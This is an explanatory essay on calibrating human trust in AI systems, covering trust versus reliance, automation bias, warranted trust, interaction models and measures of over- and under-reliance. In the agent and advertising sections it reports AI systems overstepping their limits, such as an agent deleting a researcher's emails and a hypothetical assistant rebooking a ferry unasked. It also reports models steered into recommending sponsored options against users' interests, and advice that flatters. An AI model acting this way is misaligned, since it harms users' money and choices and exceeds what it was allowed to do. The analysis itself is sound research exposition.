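# Calibrating human trust in AI systems across different ways of working with them

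## What it means for trust in an AI system to be calibrated

People ask AI systems questions, take their advice, give them work and talk to them for company. Each use requires people to judge how well the system will do what they need. Their trust is calibrated when that judgement matches how well the system performs in the case at hand, and changes when the performance changes. Researchers first developed the idea for autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, and later applied it to AI.

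Suppose two neighbours use the same chatbot. One, a tenant, asks how much notice she must give to leave her flat. She trusts its answer of one month, but her lease, in a drawer beside her, requires three, so she owes two months' extra rent. The other asks whether the manufacturer's guarantee still covers his broken washing machine. The chatbot correctly answers that it does, but he distrusts chatbots and pays for the repair himself. A general warning to trust the chatbot less might have helped only the tenant, and general reassurance might have helped only the man. Each needed an expectation that more closely matched how well the chatbot could answer their particular question.

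There are documented cases of both mistakes with older machines. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

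### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do what they need when its errors could harm them. The definition includes this risk because someone with nothing to lose has no need to trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) conclude from this that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure their trust or the model's merits. They sorted the seven datasets of ERASER, a benchmark for interpretable language processing, by how much effort the task takes a person and how much harm an error could do. Only two or three involved enough effort and potential harm for trust to be a meaningful question.

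A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually does what people expect of it in a given kind of case, and this can differ from one kind to another. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance. If its errors fall on recognisable kinds of case, a person who knows which kinds they are can reasonably trust it on the others, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged.

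Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Over-trust is expecting more of a system than it can deliver. Over-reliance is accepting an output or delegating a task when one should not, and under-reliance is turning down help that would have improved the result. The tenant over-relied because she over-trusted, while her neighbour under-relied because of too little trust.

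Trust is what a person expects of an AI system, and reliance is acting on its output. The two usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A clerk with ten minutes to file forty summaries may rely on an AI system he doesn't trust, pasting in its text while suspecting that several of the summaries contain mistakes. An experienced translator may trust the system enough to feel sure that its version of a paragraph is better than her own, and still hand in her own out of pride.

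Lee and See explain such cases with a chain from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude. Workload, lack of time, the effort of switching the machine on and a person's confidence in their own skill can all affect what the person then does. A 2002 analysis, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, sorts the errors into three kinds. Operators may not notice that they can choose between the automated and the manual way, they may misjudge which would work better, or they may knowingly take the worse option. Better-calibrated trust would help people who misjudge the options, but it would not help the translator, who knowingly took the worse one.

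A 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke showed that trust and reliance can differ. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) reports that information about an expert system helped align users' confidence with its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. If the researchers had measured only whether users took the advice, the information would have seemed nearly useless.

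Many studies record little besides how often people follow the AI. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance with such a count, although the two ideas are distinct. Appropriate reliance means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, as far as the person could tell. Counting how often people follow the AI cannot distinguish a clerk who follows it because they are in a hurry from a colleague who believes everything it says.

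### From misuse and disuse to calibration

In 1987 Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's trust in computerised decision aids. The terms that have lasted come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine doesn't. Abuse can push operators towards misuse or disuse.

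Disuse often starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. A thousand checks then produce one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right ten times out of eleven, but she misses the real fault. Her low trust in any single alarm is accurate. Whether she should still check depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, so calibrated trust alone is not enough to decide.

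Lee and See connected two behaviours, misuse and disuse, to trust. In their account, too much trust for what the automation can do leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. They drew this as a graph with the automation's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where the two match.

A person can be on the diagonal on average, however, and wrong about nearly every case. Lee and See therefore added resolution, meaning how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, meaning whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. Take a chatbot that gets half its questions about software and half about local regulations, and three people who use it:

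| | Software | Local regulations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the chatbot is right | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| How often Ana expects it to be right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| How often Ben expects it to be right | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| How often Carla expects it to be right | 94% | 66% | 80% |

All three have the average exactly right. Ana makes no distinction between the functions, so she under-trusts the chatbot on software and over-trusts it on regulations, by 15 points each. Ben has some functional specificity, since he knows where the chatbot is weaker, but his resolution is poor because his trust differs by only 4 points where the chatbot's capability differs by 30. Only Carla could use her expectations to decide which answers to check.

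Temporal specificity is how closely a person's trust follows changes in the system over time. If the chatbot's web search fails for an hour and it answers from memory, a person whose trust has high temporal specificity expects less of it for that hour, while someone with low temporal specificity still judges it by its long-run record.

These distinctions have carried over to AI almost unchanged. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, matches them to professional duties. A lawyer's duty to understand a tool's limits corresponds to calibration. The duty to verify in proportion to the task corresponds to functional specificity, because deciding how much to check requires knowing where the tool is weak. Reviewing output before using it is the reliance decision, which researchers can measure by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect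 output.

Mehrotra and colleagues found no single accepted definition of "appropriate trust" in the literature. The early study they credit with coining "trust calibration" defined it as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability, so the term has mixed expectation with behaviour from the start.

### Automation bias and complacency

In the 1980s researchers found that users of computerised decision aids tended to over-trust the advice, even when it was plainly wrong or irrelevant. They called this automation bias, or automation-induced complacency. The two terms are worth distinguishing because they match fairly well the two results of over-reliance that Parasuraman and Riley list, biased decisions and failures of monitoring.

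*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available. The tenant with her lease in the drawer is an example. Complacency is failing to watch a system because it has worked for so long, so nobody is looking when it stops working. The Royal Majesty's day off course looks more like complacency.

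Good performance is part of the reason trust becomes miscalibrated. Knee and Schryver, who studied operators of intelligent machines in the same period, traced over- and under-trust partly to consistent, reliable performance on tasks the operators did not fully understand, and warned that such performance could encourage "blind reliance". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism in present-day AI, called "calibration debt". Each satisfactory use slightly raises a person's reliance, and severe failures are too rare to bring it back down, so reliance drifts away from what the system's record would justify. The paper offers this as a perspective rather than a measured trend.

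People who are more inclined to trust automation may be better at noticing when it fails. In one of the few direct tests, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) measured people's general readiness to trust automation with a questionnaire, known as a complacency scale, and had them monitor an automated system for failures. When the system's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of the failures and low scorers 18.7 per cent. Lee and See, who report the result as unexpected, compare it with research on trust between people, in which those more inclined to trust others were also better at predicting others' trustworthiness. They conjecture that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. One result from one condition is weak evidence, but it counts against treating a high trust score as a symptom of over-trust.

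### Trust for the right reason

Someone can also arrive at the right level of trust by accident. Suppose a man expects excellent answers from a voice assistant because it has a warm, unhurried voice, and the assistant happens to be excellent. His trust matches its trustworthiness, but something is still wrong, because his trust is based on the voice and not on the quality of the answers.

Jacovi and colleagues call a person's trust in an AI system warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that the trust would change if someone changed the system's ability to do its job. They give the example of a polished visual interface. Polish and accuracy tend to occur together because a well-funded project can pay for both, but polish does not make a model accurate. Trust produced by the interface is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. They also cite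 a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy.

The man with the voice assistant fails in the same way. If someone put a much weaker model behind the same voice, he would still expect excellent answers. Unless that happens, his trust will serve him well. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a person can have unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system and never be let down by it. His level of trust is right for the current system, but his trust is not calibrated because it would not change if the system did.

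A computer's wording, like its voice, can affect users' trust without making its advice any better. According to Lee and See, computers that use phrases like "You should definitely do this" tend to appeal to dominant users, while those that use phrases like "Perhaps you should do this" tend to appeal to submissive ones.

Trust in an AI system can be warranted in two ways. A person may follow the system's actual reasoning and find that it matches what they already know about good reasoning in that field, much as a patient is reassured by a doctor who cites respectable studies. Or they may rely on the system's record, as they would with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on a record is in effect trust in the evaluation that produced it, because the record is only as reliable as that evaluation.

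Under the causal definition, warranted trust can be measured by experiment. Researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and then measure trust again. Jacovi and colleagues take the amount of change as the level of warranted trust. People need a chance to notice that the system has changed, however. Someone whose trust rests on a year of correct answers will trust the assistant just as much the morning after a silent downgrade, even though that trust came from its performance. The change in trust also needs to be compared with the change in the system, because a person who drops from full trust to none after a slight downgrade shows a very large change but is badly calibrated.

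The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which is rational on the evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) equates calibrated trust with well-grounded trust and notes that it can arise by chance, without being justified. The man with the voice assistant has trust that is well-grounded but not justified. A woman who trusts a poor system because a reputable test wrongly rated it highly has justified trust that is not well-grounded. Checking only whether the level of trust is right would pass him and fail her, even though she reasoned better. A test of calibration therefore has to find out what a person's trust responds to, as well as how high it is.

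### Whether a machine can betray anyone

Some philosophers hold that it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. They usually start from Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, which argues that people can rely on others without trusting them. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves, customers may have no choice but to keep using the local shop, and they may count on fear of the new security guards to deter another attempt. But they no longer rely on other people's good will, which for Baier is what makes trust more than mere dependence. She writes that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

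*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI for calling for AI that people can trust. Interpersonal trust requires that the person trusting has confidence in the other, believes them competent and is vulnerable to what they do. On fuller accounts, betrayal must also be possible, and the trusted party must act from good will or from a commitment for which others can hold them responsible. Ryan argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but not the others, because it feels nothing towards its users and bears no moral responsibility. In Ryan's view, speaking of trust in AI also shifts responsibility away from its makers. *Keep Trusting* quotes Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, as calling the guiding idea of a trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

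Ryan confined the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific or limited tasks, and today's general-purpose models only loosely fit that description. The argument still holds fairly well, because it depends on feeling and responsibility, and a wider range of skills doesn't give a system either. It also matters for more than word choice. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, tie honesty to trust rather than mere reliance, and conclude that honesty is a standard only for systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

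The boundary between betrayal and disappointment is less clear than the argument requires. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of the literature for dropping the middle term in Baier's sentence, being let down, which is neither betrayal nor simple disappointment. One of Ryan's own examples seems to belong in this middle category. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. He reports feeling let down by it, but grants that calling this betrayal would be unfair. Ryan classifies the case as disappointment.

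For calibration, the better reply is to concede Ryan's point about the word "trust" and use it to mean expectation. We can still ask whether a person's expectation matches what the system does, because that question requires only the confidence, competence and vulnerability that Ryan allows. Some philosophers already use "trust" in roughly this way. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low. The standard objection is that these views cannot distinguish trust from mere reliance. That objection loses its force in the study of automation, where "reliance" means conduct, and the clerk and the translator show that people's conduct does not always follow their expectations. Calling both "reliance" would hide this difference. *From Process to Evidence* avoids the dispute, without weakening its analysis, by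 referring to a lawyer's confidence in a tool instead of trust.

Treating trust as an expectation also makes it compatible with checking. An engineer can expect a system to be right 99 times in 100 and still inspect every output, because a single error could be ruinous. On several philosophical accounts of trust, by contrast, the more one monitors a person, the less one trusts them.

Two parts of the objection still hold. First, when a company quietly replaces the model behind a familiar name, its customers may properly feel betrayed by the people who made that decision. Second, some users do expect good will from the system, most obviously those who use it for companionship. If Ryan is right that it has none, they expect more than it can deliver, which is over-trust in the ordinary sense, however accurate its answers are.

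## Ways of working with an AI system and what each asks a person to trust

People who talk to an AI system for company expect different things from it than people who ask it about a lease. An interaction model is a way of dividing work between a person and an AI system. Most classifications rank these models by how much control the person keeps. This ranking suits agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, but it hardly applies to companionship.

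### Scales of control

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. The paper sorts agents by the role left to the user and illustrates every role with the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

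- An operator plans the research herself. The agent suggests search queries, or summarises a report when she asks.
- A collaborator draws up the plan together with the agent and keeps some of the tasks. She can edit its work or take over at any moment.
- A consultant leaves the planning and most of the work to the agent, which asks for her views along the way. She can request changes but may have no means of taking over.
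- An approver deals with the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission, for example to log in to a database.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

Consultants and approvers both mostly wait for the agent to come to them, but they differ in what it asks of them. When the agent is ready to write its final report, it asks a consultant what she wants from the report, whereas it shows an approver a format it has already chosen, which she accepts or rejects. An approver can easily agree to things she has barely looked at, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the role's open problems.

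They keep the model, its tools and its computer the same in all five versions because they regard autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple calculations. People therefore can't judge from a high benchmark score how exposed they will be to an agent's errors.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, name the levels of their scale after the AI's role rather than the user's. As a tool, the AI automates small sub-tasks under full human control, like a grammar checker. As a consultant, it does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, when someone calls on it. As a collaborator, it is the person's equal. As an expert, it leads while the person gives guidance, and as an agent, it is fully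 autonomous. The consultant here is the AI, which advises the person, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the person, who advises the AI.

Morris and colleagues also attach risks to each role, listing over-reliance under "tool" and over-trust under "consultant". This division is too neat, since people can over-rely on an agent at least as easily as on a grammar checker. In 2023, Morris and colleagues described autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". By June 2025, Feng and colleagues listed Devin, an agent that writes software, as a system whose user is only an approver.

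*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations with a similar scale, the five-step Human Agency Scale, which runs from an AI that handles the task alone to one that cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Users don't always know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how much it would do in response.

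All these scales require a task, but someone who talks to a chatbot out of loneliness has none to hand over. Morris and colleagues mention social interaction with AI-generated personalities, but they put it under "collaborator" as a form of entertainment, alongside training with a chess program. They list one-sided emotional attachment as a risk.

Control is also a poor guide to how much someone has at stake. A companion that only replies to messages has very little autonomy, yet it may affect its user's life far more than an agent that sorts her files. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) adds that people may credit companions with more autonomy and emotional capacity than the companions have. Similarly, an adviser takes no action and leaves the decision to the person, but its advice may still determine what she does.

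Some researchers classify by relationship instead. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that what counts as cooperation depends on the AI system's social role. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) classifies systems by the human state they are meant to model or change, the relationship the user is in, and the system's part in that relationship. A health companion, for example, might act as a coach, a caregiver or an advocate. These schemes can cover companionship, but they don't show who can stop a task that is going wrong, so they complement the scales of control but cannot replace them.

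### Tool or teammate

Many people use a simpler contrast, between a tool and a teammate. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) found that designers and developers first considered whether a language model could be a tool under clear human control or a teammate with shared or ambiguous agency.

The word "teammate" covers very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 54 experiments on human-AI teams. In the largest group, of 18 experiments, the AI recommends something, such as a label for a photograph, and a person makes the final decision. The person could do the whole task alone, so Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how this AI is more than a tool. In a group of four experiments, the person and the AI have the same job and share the lead, as when both drive cars to score goals in the video game *Rocket League*. Teams in the two groups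 are organised in almost entirely different ways, and Hughes and Habli conclude that findings from one group are unlikely to transfer to the other. An experiment on when people accept a recommended label is therefore weak evidence about how they trust an AI that acts alongside them.

*AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 works from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that current systems remain largely passive tools. The works concern decision support, where a system typically makes a recommendation and waits, so the conclusion does not extend to agents like Devin. The review also reports that fluent explanations often raised trust without improving decisions, so making an AI adviser sound more like a colleague could leave people's trust less well calibrated. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's warning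 that treating AI as a teammate could lead people to lose control of it.

### Four things to trust

Identifying what a person is trusting helps to calibrate that trust. What they are trusting differs between four common interaction models, as do the errors and the ways to catch them.

| Interaction model | What the person trusts | What an error looks like | When it shows | Who can check, and at what cost |
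|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | A statement | A false or invented fact | When someone looks it up, or when the person acts on it | Anyone with a good source, often within minutes |
| Personal advice | A judgement | Advice that overlooks something important or merely flatters | Months or years later, if ever | A friend or professional who knows the circumstances, for some time or a fee, and never conclusively |
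| Agent work | A chain of actions | A wrong step, sometimes hidden behind a result that looks finished | At once or weeks later, perhaps when nobody can undo it | The user or a specialist, by reading the log and testing the result, which can take as long as the work itself |
| Companionship | A relationship | A slow harm, such as losing touch with friends, or a sudden loss when the company changes the system | Over months, and rarely in a single conversation | The user and those close to her, by paying attention for a long time and raising an awkward subject |

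One system often fills several of these roles. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the users in its dataset treated ChatGPT as an adviser in 47.6 per cent of conversation turns, as an assistant in 38.1 per cent and as a companion in 14.2 per cent. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports interviews with users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app. Of the 15 ChatGPT users, 13 approached it mainly as a productivity tool or personal assistant, but the interviews also showed people shifting between assistance and companionship within one system.

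Irene, a hypothetical guesthouse owner on an island, uses one AI assistant for everything. At breakfast she asks it when the last ferry leaves on Sunday, and it answers 18:40. She can check the ferry company's timetable in a minute. If she doesn't check and the answer is wrong, she will discover the mistake when she gets to the pier.

At lunch she asks the assistant whether to lend her brother £8,000 to open a restaurant. The assistant has only her account of him, and it recommends the loan. A sensible loan can still go wrong, so if the restaurant fails in two years, that won't prove the advice was bad. If she refuses, she will never learn how the loan would have turned out. Half an hour with a friend who knows her brother could help her more than anything she could look up.

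In the afternoon the assistant clears her inbox, answering guests and deleting several hundred old emails. It also books her a trip to the mainland, comparing hotels and paying for one. When a supplier rings to complain, she discovers that one of the deleted emails was an unpaid invoice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a news report of a similar real case, in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to an AI safety researcher at Meta.

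In the evening she talks to the assistant about her brother for an hour and feels better. Everything it tells her may be true, but she used to ring a friend on evenings like this and hasn't since the spring.

Suppose the assistant answers 97 per cent of Irene's factual questions correctly, and she trusts it to the same degree in everything. That level of trust is right when she asks for a ferry time but much too high when she asks it to book a trip, even if it is equally good at each step. If the booking takes 20 steps, each succeeds 97 per cent of the time independently of the others, and any failure spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better. But if Irene lowered her trust to 54 per cent for everything, she would waste time checking ferry times that are nearly always right.

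Neither figure helps her with the loan, because there is no list of correct answers to score the advice against. In the evening she expects the conversation to be good for her and is hardly concerned with correct answers. A year of accurate ferry times is not evidence that the conversation will be good for her.

### Competence and whose interest the system serves

When the assistant books a hotel, Irene has to trust that it can find a good one and that it will choose for her benefit rather than a hotel chain's. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) calls these competence and alignment, and considers both in the assistant and in the company that develops it.

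An assistant can fail to serve its user by accident or by design. In Manzini and colleagues' example of an accident, developers train a medical assistant on an online forum where non-experts discuss illness, and it gives advice that sounds convincing but is unsafe. In their example of design, which is much like Irene's trip, an assistant is more likely to pick airlines and hotels that have paid to be chosen, while its user thinks of it as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her.

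A person can expect a system to serve their interests without believing that it has feelings. Ryan may be right that AI has no good will towards anyone, but its training and instructions can still favour the user or the advertiser, much as a supermarket's layout favours the shop. Researchers can also measure the two kinds of trust separately. The questionnaire in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) has some statements about whether an assistant "has my best interests in mind" and others about its honesty and its capability.

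An assistant's record of accurate answers is evidence of its competence, but only weak evidence of whose interests it serves. An assistant that favours an advertiser can still be accurate wherever the advertiser has nothing to gain. Greater competence can make a conflict of interest more dangerous, because a more capable assistant can be better at selling. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) compares the chatbot to a trained salesperson.

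The conflict is now real, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the major services have so far labelled their advertisements and visibly separated them from the answers. But an operator can also influence the answers themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. Users have some defence, because they can add a short request of their own. Of four such requests tested in the same paper, the most effective cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models and to zero in two from OpenAI. However, a user has to suspect a problem before she thinks of adding one.

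*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose sponsored e-books much more often after active persuasion in conversation than when the books had paid placement in ordinary search results. The persuasion did not significantly reduce how often people preferred keeping their book to receiving a dollar, so there is no clear sign that it led them to choose books they valued less.

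For the ferry time, competence is nearly all that matters, because nobody gains from telling Irene the wrong hour. In agent work, the assistant's interests matter too, since it spends her money and may hold her passwords. Interests matter more in advice than in factual answers, because she has no timetable to check the advice against. Biased advice might serve an advertiser, or it might tell her what she wants to hear and keep her coming back. Interests probably matter most in companionship. Today's models converse well enough, but it is harder to tell whether the company designed the companion to leave her better off or to keep her talking.

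### Two hard cases

Suppose Irene's assistant sees a storm forecast for Sunday and moves her ferry booking to Saturday without asking. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, but nobody issued one here. *The New Social Image* (2026) fits this case better because it distinguishes systems by who starts an action and who confirms it. A reactive system waits for the user, a proactive one starts an action but leaves the user in control of it, and an autonomous one acts without confirmation.

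The interaction model depends on what the system does in each episode of use, not on the product. If the assistant had only suggested the change, Irene would have had advice to judge. Because it changed the booking, it was acting as an agent, even though it looks like a chatbot.

Irene also has to trust the assistant more when it does work she didn't request, because it chooses the goal and the timing as well as the steps. *Proactive Computing* (2026) says that users of proactive systems must believe that the system understands the situation and acts in their interest. This work is also harder to check, because Irene can't review a change she doesn't know about. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) says that trust scales developed for reactive systems are of limited use for proactive ones.

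Companions can also act unasked. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses the term "autonomous drift" for an agent that departs from any plan its user could be said to have endorsed, and its main example is a companion. A companion that acts unasked belongs in two rows of the table, and its user has to watch for both kinds of error.

The other hard case is a programmer who has worked with the same coding agent for a year, has given it a nickname and would miss it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) observes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architectures, so a companion is distinguished by its relational purpose. By that standard, he still has a coding agent, not a companion. Bugs look the same and are found the same way however fond he is of the agent, but his fondness may lead him to skip a review that he would have given a stranger's code. Manzini and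 colleagues cite evidence that human-like behaviour can make up for low reliability in winning people's trust.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes a more favourable view of such bonds. It compares soldiers who work with AI to military dog handlers, and argues that camaraderie leads to stronger teams and to trust that goes beyond performance. In its proposal, however, handlers also help troubleshoot and repair their system. This teaches them why it fails, which a programmer would not learn from liking an agent's cheerful manner.

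The causal test of Jacovi and colleagues applies to him as it did to the man with the voice assistant. If a worse model replaced this one but kept its manner, his trust in the code should fall as bugs appeared, even if he still liked the model. If the manner changed instead and the code stayed as good, he would have no reason to review the code more closely. He might still feel that he had lost something, and that loss belongs in the companionship row.

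## Counting over-reliance and under-reliance on advice

Reliance is easiest to count when an AI system gives advice on questions with known right answers, because researchers can then mark both the advice and what people do with it as right or wrong. Most such experiments use the judge-advisor design, which comes from older research on advice between people. The judge is the person who makes the decision, and the advisor, here an AI system, only makes recommendations.

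Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, applied the design to hotel reviews, some genuine and some written by crowd workers as fakes. A participant read a review, decided whether it was genuine and rated her confidence. She then saw the AI's verdict and could keep or change her answer. Each participant judged 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for every correct decision.

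A participant's first answer, given before she sees the AI's advice, helps distinguish two mistakes that lead to the same final answer. Suppose the AI calls a fake review genuine, and the participant's final answer is also "genuine". If she first answered "fake", she gave up a right answer after seeing the advice. If she first answered "genuine", she might well have made the same mistake alone.

### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

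The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction covers only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice, and is the share of these in which the person changed to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

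A man guesses that a parcel weighs 10 kg, the AI estimates 14 kg, and he settles on 13 kg. He has moved three of the four kilograms towards the AI's estimate, so his weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if he had ignored the advice and 1 if he had adopted it completely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines all three measures, but its appendix swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice.

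None of these measures depends on the right answer. If the parcel weighs 14 kg, the man should have moved his estimate further, and if it weighs 10 kg, he shouldn't have moved it at all, but the weight of advice is 0.75 either way. The agreement rate also counts cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so someone who ignores every piece of advice can still have a high agreement rate.

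### Four outcomes and two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both. These can end in four ways:

- The first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the person takes it (correct AI reliance).
- The first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the person rejects it (under-reliance).
- The first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person rejects it (correct self-reliance).
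- The first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person takes it (over-reliance).

Two ratios summarise them:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

A person who always knew when to follow the AI's advice would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal, because some of an AI's errors are random and nobody could recognise them.

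Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Alone, each gets 60 right. The AI gets 80 right, and its errors are independent of theirs. Each person and the AI are then both right on 48 questions and both wrong on 8. Only the AI is right on 32, and only the person on 12. Ann and Ben keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it, so they differ only in how they handle the 44 disagreements. The table compares them with someone who ignores the AI and someone who always follows it.

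| | Ignores the AI | Ann | Ben | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice taken, out of 32 | 0 | 24 | 20 | 32 |
| Wrong advice taken, out of 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Agreement rate | 56% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| Switch fraction | 0% | 75% | 52% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Relative self-reliance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Final answers right | 60 | 75 | 77 | 80 |

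Ann takes 75 per cent of the right advice and 75 per cent of the wrong advice. She can't tell them apart, and would do as well by following the AI at random three times in four. Ben takes 63 per cent of the right advice but only 25 per cent of the wrong advice, so he can tell them apart somewhat. Yet his final score is only two points better than Ann's, and the person who always follows the AI beats them both.

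Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone who cannot tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice, and follows it in a proportion *p* of disagreements, will get 60 + 20*p* answers right on average, so following the AI more often raises the score. At 85 per cent, this person matches Ben's 77. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) makes the same point in general terms, and adds that two interventions can raise accuracy equally, one by making people follow the AI more and the other by making them follow it less. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schöffer et al., 2025) later stresses that researchers should distinguish how people rely on AI from how good their decisions are.

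To beat the AI alone, a person has to save more answers by rejecting wrong advice than she loses by rejecting right advice. Ann saves 3 and loses 8, while Ben saves 9 and loses 12. A person with Ann's relative AI reliance and Ben's relative self-reliance would save 9 and lose 8, finishing with 81 right answers. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person with advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. Ben's reliance is therefore not appropriate, even though he judges advice much better than Ann does.

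### Following too often or in the wrong cases

Ann and Ben fall short for different reasons. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate these reasons by comparing a person with two ideal decision-makers. The first makes the best possible use of the information in each case. The second does too, but must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. The difference between the two ideal scores is the loss from relying too much or too little. The rest of the person's shortfall is the loss from poor discrimination.

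Suppose the questions contain enough clues for an ideal decision-maker to recognise every piece of wrong advice. The best possible score is then 92, because the person and the AI are both wrong on 8 questions. To reach it, the decision-maker must follow the AI in 32 of the 44 disagreements. Ann follows it in 33. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 33 times would score 91, so Ann loses only 1 point by relying on the AI too much and 16 by relying on it in the wrong cases. Ben follows the AI 23 times, for which the ideal score is 83, so he loses 9 points by relying on it too little and 6 by relying on it in the wrong cases. Ann therefore needs practice in spotting errors, while Ben would gain more from following the AI more often.

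If the questions contain no useful clues, however, an ideal decision-maker would always side with the AI, because it is right more often, and Ann would be relying on it too little. (Whether real people can reasonably follow an AI without checking is a separate question.) Ben's result suggests that there were some clues, because someone who had no clues and followed the AI as often as he did would average about 70.

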